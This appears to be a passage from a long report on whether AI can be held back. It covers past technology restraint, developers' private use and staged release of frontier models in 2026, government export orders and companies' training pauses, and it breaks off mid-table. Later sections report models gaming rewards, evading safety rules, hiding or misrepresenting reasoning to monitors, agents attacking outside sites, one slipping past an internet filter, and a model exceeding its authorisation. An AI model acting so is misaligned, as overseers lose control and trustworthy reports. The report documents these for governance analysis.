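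Patent secrecy orders restrict disclosure, but they don't stop the government from using the invention. The U.S. Code lets an inventor claim compensation for "the use of the invention by the Government", starting from the date of first use. The thousands of secrecy orders therefore show that a government can use a technology while keeping other people from learning about it, but they are poor evidence that governments prevent technologies.

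Alton Hornback applied for a patent on a sensor in 1986 and received a secrecy order in 1987. The government lifted the order in 1999, and he got his patent the next year. He sued for compensation, saying the government had used his invention. The court held that the Invention Secrecy Act gave him no claim for any use after the patent was issued, according to the law firm Finnegan. Two other inventors settled their claim against the Air Force for $63,000 in 2015. Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

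The Act would be a weak tool against a private AI model because it works through patent applications. A developer can run a model for years without filing one, and Anton and Yao would expect it not to file for a large discovery. An order also can't recall what an inventor has already published. Nestor argues that this problem has grown since 2013, when a change in patent law gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before filing.

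### How often restraint has held

There is no reliable estimate of how often technologies are stopped or held back. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to collect cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people (*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*). Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated, along with about a dozen that it considers plausible but hasn't checked.

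Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is one technology that was held back. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners blocked even small experiments. But the taboo on studying it weakened quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

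The other two are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Italy banned nuclear power while France relied on it. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, but none for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by other methods. AI Impacts thinks regulators are cautious partly because they get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it works.

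AI Impacts is unsure how tempting these technologies were, because a technology could have been worth a trillion dollars in total but far less to any one decision-maker. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone nearby, but the power station's owner can't charge them for it. A vaccine company might not have earned much more by finishing a month or two earlier.

AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas draws on a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were never built are easy to forget.

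Some of Maas's examples look doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but heavy batteries and short range must have mattered too. Other projects ended because of cost or political infighting. He describes his full list as still in progress, and his ratings of the strength of restraint are subjective. In *No True Scotland* he defends counting even very old and obscure cases, but grants that there may be more to learn from recent ones.

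If about 35 governments considered building a nuclear bomb and ten eventually did, roughly seven in ten held back. Even that high rate of restraint didn't prevent nuclear weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, but nine countries still have theirs.

The table sorts the main cases by what happened to the technology itself.

| Outcome | Technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full prevention so far | Cloned babies | No verified birth |
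| Full prevention so far | Teller's giant bomb | Nobody built it |
| Delay | Recombinant DNA | Scientists paused some experiments for about seven months |
| Delay | Magnetic recording in the United States | AT&T held it back for perhaps a decade |
| Delay | Challenge trials for covid vaccines | The first came after regulators had approved several vaccines |
| A few users remained | Biological weapons | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
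| A few users remained | Heritable gene editing | One scientist broke the agreement in secret |
| A few users remained | Nuclear weapons | Most governments held back, and nine countries have them |
| A few users remained | Inventions under secrecy orders | The government can use them while others stay silent |

In both cases of full prevention, hardly anyone had a strong reason to want the technology. Even a government that wanted to destroy a city did not need Teller's bomb, because it could use several smaller ones. The technologies that offered more to whoever broke the rule either arrived late or stayed with a few users. This pattern is only rough, because the cases are few and were chosen for being well known, but one would expect it if private gain makes restraint harder.

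### Whether AI meets the conditions

The cases suggest that prevention is most likely when breaking the rule brings little private gain, when others can see a breach, when a few suppliers control something essential, and when almost everyone finds the technology repugnant.

Low private gain is the test that AI fails most clearly. Maas thinks governments found it easier to abandon projects that were long and uncertain and produced nothing useful to sell along the way. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next. AI Impacts also expects profits from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering.

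Satellites can photograph a large AI data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but AI inspectors would need access to the computers or reliable records of their use, and a developer with something to hide would resist providing either.

AI hardware has few suppliers, which makes AI easier to restrict. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Governments that controlled these companies could slow everyone else down. They would have less power over chips that developers already own, and better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips a given model needs. The Soviet germ programme had no similar bottleneck, since many countries could grow bacteria.

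AI provokes less shared revulsion than cloned babies or germ weapons do. Many people fear what more powerful systems might do, but millions also use today's systems at work. AI Impacts notes that the taboo on geoengineering worked partly because the research was at an early stage, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. A serious accident could change opinion quickly. Past disasters did a lot to turn people against nuclear power, but countries reacted differently, so one AI accident might not lead to the same rules everywhere.

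With AI, prevention would also have to succeed almost every time. Rules that stopped nine out of ten nuclear power stations would remove most of the risk from nuclear waste, but if a single AI system could transform the economy or the balance of power, stopping nine out of ten such systems would leave one developer with a capability nobody else had. A common limit like the one Pachocki has proposed would have to bind every developer able to cross it, including any working in secret for a government.

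Whether a ban slows a technology also depends on what it covers. When regulators stopped companies from building nuclear power stations, engineers could not learn to build them more cheaply, so the technology improved more slowly. A ban on selling an AI model might not have this effect, because its developer can still learn from using it internally. A ban meant to prevent the capability from being developed would have to cover training and internal use as well as sales, and the governments enforcing it would have to accept the same limits on their own armies and intelligence agencies.

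## How developers used and released their strongest models

AI developers already use their newest models internally for weeks or months before customers can buy them. In 2026, some also began selling one version of a model to the public while giving a more capable version only to organisations they had approved.

### From first use to general release

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. This estimate comes from Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organization Redwood Research. For o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, he counts ten months, from November 2023, when an OpenAI project called Q* already existed, to the model's release in September 2024. If Q* was only an early trial of the method, OpenAI's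 staff had a finished o1 for less than ten months.

The table leaves out people who only tested a model's safety.

| Model | First known use inside the company | First outside use | General release | Who had it in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022, when pretraining ended | By February 2023 | March 2023 | OpenAI, then Microsoft and a few other partners |
| o1 | By November 2023, counting Q* | September 2024 | September 2024, as a preview | OpenAI |
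| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | About March 2026 | None, but Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, came out on 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, then about 50 organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Early September 2026, without its strongest cyber functions | OpenAI, then selected organisations for a few days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | By 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026, for paying users | Google, the US government, security experts and other testers |
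| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 8 September 2026 | None known | None by 29 November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Research version of Claude | By 15 November 2026 | None known | None by 24 November 2026 | Anthropic |

The waits look shorter in 2026. Fifteen weeks passed between Anthropic's first use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Buck thinks competition has forced developers to move faster, and that OpenAI probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He expects this to change if one company's models speed up its research so much that it pulls clearly ahead, because that company would then face less pressure to release them.

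OpenAI appears to have used Astra internally for at least about five weeks before releasing it. The exact length is unknown because OpenAI was already using the model when it first mentioned doing so. Argon lacks even an approximate date of first internal use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after reviewing how the model behaved. The company wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human supervision than it had given earlier models.

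Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the details of many of them secret until someone could fix them, but published digital fingerprints of its findings so it could later prove what it had known.

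On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

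Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million per organisation on average. After that, the organisations would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, whose software anyone can inspect and reuse. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to publish its own findings within 90 days.

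Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to sell models of that class once it had better safeguards. In June it released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Later that month, the US government made Anthropic briefly suspend access to both.

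On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access. Security teams can apply for these levels, so a security company that Anthropic hadn't invited in April could request access six months later, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### A head start for defenders or for large firms

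Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called Glasswing a departure from how developers had previously released such models. Anthropic justifies it by arguing that defenders need time to adapt before attackers get the same skill. When Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of Mythos.

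But defenders outside the programme had to wait too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reports that some security experts and software developers, especially open-source developers, wanted Anthropic to release the model to every defender. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access, but Anthropic chose which of them got it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Nolan that the most striking thing was how much everyone now relied on a few private actors who aren't accountable to the public.

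Some partners could also gain commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services and had a tool that many smaller competitors lacked. If either won a customer by finding flaws its competitors couldn't, that would count as exploitation, whereas a bank repairing its own systems would not. Nolan reports objections to the exclusion but gives no example of a company that lost business because of it.

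The partners' advantage may also have been smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Researchers at the security company AISLE gave freely downloadable models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and the models detected several of them. This was a much easier test, because the researchers already knew where to look. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and confirming that an attacker could use it. A skilled team might still get similar results from smaller models by splitting up a large program. If so, Glasswing gave its members less of an advantage and the public less protection from attackers.

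Some analysts dismissed the limited release as marketing. It certainly attracted attention, but Anthropic could have wanted publicity and also believed in the danger.

Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so Anthropic was giving some of its competitors access to its best model. But it gave them access for security work, while its own staff used the model much more widely. Anthropic was therefore better placed than any partner to benefit from Mythos Preview in AI research, a point that rarely came up in the public argument about Glasswing.

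### Astra and Argon

By 1 August 2026, OpenAI had used what it called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade, and that it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem at an existing model's prices. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

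OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company tests its models on open research problems during development. In May, OpenAI had announced that another unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

OpenAI began giving Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and said paying ChatGPT users and business customers would get it over the following days. On 8 September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) described it as released that week. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers but said it planned to widen access.

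Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon: our next era of frontier intelligence*. AFP reported in Arab News that only vetted cybersecurity experts would get it at first, and that Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access. According to Google, one early tester used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed patients' personal information.

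Google opened the model to paying customers 13 days later, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon: Built to solve your hardest problems*. The headline promised access "for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free Gemini users still couldn't get it. Google also reserved a separate version with special cybersecurity abilities for vetted defenders. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google planned to add hundreds of collaborators to the programme that supplies this version.

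By October, three leading developers were therefore selling a general model while reserving stronger cyber functions for users they had approved. Restricted access now continued after general release. In November, nine months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, ordinary customers still couldn't buy Anthropic's newest model without the extra safeguards.

### Hundreds of results from one unreleased model

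On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an internal model. They covered 372 groups of related results, in fields from geometry to computer science. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group came from a different problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to published results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service for individuals.

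OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

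Seven weeks after publication, about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs written in the proof-checking language Lean, according to OpenAI's online collection, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought some unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

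A correct proof may still be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era for mathematics. Both could be right, because a badly written proof can still settle an important question.

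Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that found it, but they can't check OpenAI's claims about how the model works. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper had come from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI hadn't published the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland said people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. OpenAI says it is working on a release but has given no date.

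### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

The same model had already produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI announced on 8 September. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took it up after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. The company reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. Buckmaster said OpenAI had followed the same route he and Alpöge were taking with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The two also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used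 their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Even without the disputed allegation, this looks like private use for advantage. OpenAI had a model its rivals couldn't use, and it spent heavily to finish a race they might have won. With the same model and enough computing power, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have had a better chance of finishing first. OpenAI gained prestige and a demonstration for potential customers and investors, though no one outside the company can say how much these were worth. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

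### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In a second announcement that day, Alpöge said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which is also a Millennium Prize Problem. According to the hypothesis, the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even whole numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Mathematicians use the function to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

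The announcement didn't identify the version of Claude, but Mills later described it as an unreleased research version. In August, Anthropic had said it was working on the problem with Claude but didn't expect its methods to lead to a proof.

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had examined. The communities made four checks:

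1. They confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was right.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same exported proof without errors.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. Several proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The last check reduces the risk that a bug in Lean let a false proof through, because programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, based on standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Alpöge says his work also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a wider version, but the communities' certificate names only the original.

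Mathematicians still have to find out why the proof works. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he didn't yet understand it, but that he would very likely find it convincing because it had passed a computer check. Alpöge has acknowledged that he hasn't mastered all the related mathematics.

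The Clay Institute hadn't decided by early December whether to give him the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Mathematicians are still studying a separate 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who didn't use AI and had shared his work with colleagues months earlier.

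Alpöge says he found the proof late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it. He published on Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Five days is in principle long enough for the kind of trading Hirshleifer described, but a company about to sell shares would normally want impressive news to come out before the sale. In Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the timing "horrible" and says he couldn't bear to wait any longer.

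### What employees told Axios

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, Mills reported that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release future frontier models at all. More than two dozen unnamed people told her that staff were struggling to make the companies' far more powerful unreleased models safe enough to sell.

Her sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Second, researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering, but the sources said some of the newest models hide this reasoning or write a version that misleads the people checking it.

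Some people see keeping the strongest models inside the companies as a solution. A developer could sell products for business, science or mathematics and reserve its frontier model for staff. Buck had already noted that finished products bring higher profit margins than direct access to a model and reveal less to outsiders about how it works. They would probably also give rivals less useful material for distillation. The arrangement would therefore protect a developer's lead even if the developer's only motive was safety.

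OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models.

Mills's sources are most convincing on points that other evidence supports. The mathematics results show that both companies had capable models they weren't selling. OpenAI had also reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. The internal debate is probably also real, since so many people described it.

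Her report is weaker evidence of the gap's size. "Far more powerful" could mean that a model completes twice as many research tasks or a hundred times as many, and Mills gives no test scores for comparing the internal models with public ones. She writes that many employees think the models can't be released safely, but two dozen people can't show what share of thousands of employees agree.

Worried employees are also more likely to contact a journalist. Some may have wanted to pressure their managers, and those who own shares could benefit if investors believe their company has an extraordinary model. The accounts may still be true, but these are reasons not to infer from them that either company has a decisive lead.

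### Advantage and secrecy

Developers normally have their strongest models before anyone else, but it is harder to determine how much advantage this gives them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely before the public had a comparable model, and Google reported that Argon had increased the amount of code its teams submitted with AI agents. AI Frontiers describes an older example, an internal coding assistant called Gemini for Google that Google trained on its own private data. These tools can give a developer an advantage over companies without them, but a competitor with its own unreleased model may be getting similar help.

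None of these cases comes close to Halden's private year of patents and research. The developers mostly used the models for software, research and public demonstrations, and in Glasswing's case for repairing other companies' products. This pattern may partly reflect which uses become public. Mathematicians have to publish a proof to get credit for it, but traders and spies benefit from secrecy, and a developer that has found a cheaper way to train models has little reason to announce it.

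In July, Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing to find weaknesses in cryptography with Mythos Preview, and it published the work, which a spy agency might have preferred to keep secret. IBM had earlier discovered a way to attack encryption and kept it secret for well over a decade. Anthropic's decision shows that developers don't always keep such discoveries secret when they could, but a public example can't show how often they do.

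Developers announced most of the models in the table while withholding them. OpenAI had done the same in July 2025, when it said an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the company didn't plan to release that model or a similar one for months. Announcing a withheld model can impress investors, attract researchers and, when the model is good at hacking, warn people to prepare.

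The closest known case to Halden's silence is o1, which Buck says OpenAI kept secret for ten months. He now thinks outsiders learn about new capabilities almost as soon as most employees do. He guesses that working inside a frontier developer would be about as informative for him as seeing public news and industry rumours 2.5 months early. He is a well-connected researcher who often talks to employees, so the gap is probably larger for most people. Even someone who hears about a model on its first day can't use it until the developer grants access or a rival builds one as capable.

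## Attempts by governments and companies to hold AI back

In 2026 the US government twice kept a leading model from the public for a few weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. The table shows what each intervention stopped and who could still use the model or held its weights.

| Intervention | What stopped | Who had to wait | How long | Who still had the capability |
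|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 12 June | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers, and Anthropic's foreign employees | 14 days for some American users of Mythos 5, 19 days for users of Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | General release | Everyone except a few approved partners | 13 days | OpenAI and the partners |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training of its latest models | OpenAI | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | OpenAI |
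| Anthropic's summer pause | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Anthropic | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI | Until OpenAI trusted new safeguards | OpenAI, with limits on use |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Customers | No new date | OpenAI |

### A voluntary head start for the government

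On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their strongest models before release. He had been due to sign a broader draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

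The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a queue:

1. Officials develop secret tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
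3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it is ready.

The public may wait much longer than 30 days, because the period ends when the partners get access, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves or restrict what the developer's own staff do with it. A developer can refuse to take part, since the order says it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

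The order's stated purpose is defence. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and it kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for more than five years. An agency that operates this way could use its 30 days with a model to collect new flaws. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models, so the details of the framework matter a great deal.

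Few people have been able to read the Trump administration's framework for testing AI models. Officials finalised it in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they still hadn't published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said that large companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out. This puts small developers at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for a review whose rules they haven't seen.

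### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration issued a compulsory one. It required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June.

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its model Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict what people can send abroad. American rules can also treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export, so the order covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees as well as a French bank. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

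The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, including some from competitors, which makes the claim easier to check.

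The government reversed the order in steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, returned the next day.

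For those five days, a government-approved group could use the more powerful version while the public couldn't use even the restricted one. Anthropic never lost the model. The order named its foreign employees, which implies that its American employees could still use it.

After the government restricted who could use its models, Anthropic trained a new filter to end the dispute. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company also promised the government earlier access to models that matter for national security, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

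In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order showed that the government could take a leading model off the market within hours by sending one letter, without a new law or a court hearing. In *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Axios described the resulting system as ad hoc, because the government still hadn't decided what role it wanted in testing models before release.

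### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models during the dispute over Fable 5. On 26 June it gave them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for this. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. Bloomberg also counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

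OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, because it kept the best tools from developers, companies and defenders who needed them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," TechCentral reported.

The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days later. The delay might not matter much to most customers, but a security company on the list could use it to win business from one that wasn't. The government would have helped decide which companies were on the list.

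OpenAI had judged Sol, the strongest of the models, to be below its "Critical" level for hacking. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but hadn't produced a complete working attack without human help. The government asked for a delay even though OpenAI thought the model safe enough to sell. A more dangerous model might face a longer delay.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the government shifted its focus from release to companies' internal practices. Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a separate order, signed the same day, that replaced the term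 "artificial intelligence".

Officials and companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each company is to set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

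These measures could apply to a model that only employees use, to which the 30-day window may never apply. An auditor might also notice that a company has a far stronger model than any it sells. But no company has to stop training or share what it has by any of the dates announced in December, so the accord could make private use safer without shortening the time it lasts.

### When the companies stopped themselves

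By then the companies had stopped some of their own work after their models behaved in unintended ways. In July OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 18 August it said that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August.

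OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. The company had been using the model on mathematics since at least 1 August, although Reuters reported that it stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. So the August pause slowed OpenAI's next models, but the company could still use Astra for much of that time.

Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. These measures too affected how it trained and tested models, while staff and customers kept using the existing ones.

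OpenAI's second pause went further. On 20 September one of its agents got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't run programs, search the web or carry out experiments on a computer. Most private uses that would give a developer a lasting lead, especially AI research, need these abilities.

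OpenAI said that it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no end date. The delay could not undo what the models had already produced. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had been using since at least 8 September.

A few days after the second pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't stop employees from using it, though the pause on tools would have limited their use while it lasted.

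A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon five days after OpenAI confirmed its September pause. If OpenAI had a three-month lead and paused for one month, it might restart with a two-month lead. A developer that fears losing its lead will pause only as long as it must, unless its rivals pause too.

### A common limit based on prediction

To solve this problem, Jakub Pachocki proposes a common limit on how advanced models can be. Developers would cross it only after reaching a safety milestone, which might be a new way of monitoring models to replace reading their written reasoning. Setting the limit requires a measure of how advanced a model is, and Pachocki suggests using perplexity together with other measurements.

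Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are n of them, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.92. The perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

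The table uses the log-perplexities that OpenAI published, which it measured on its internal computer code. The other two columns assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
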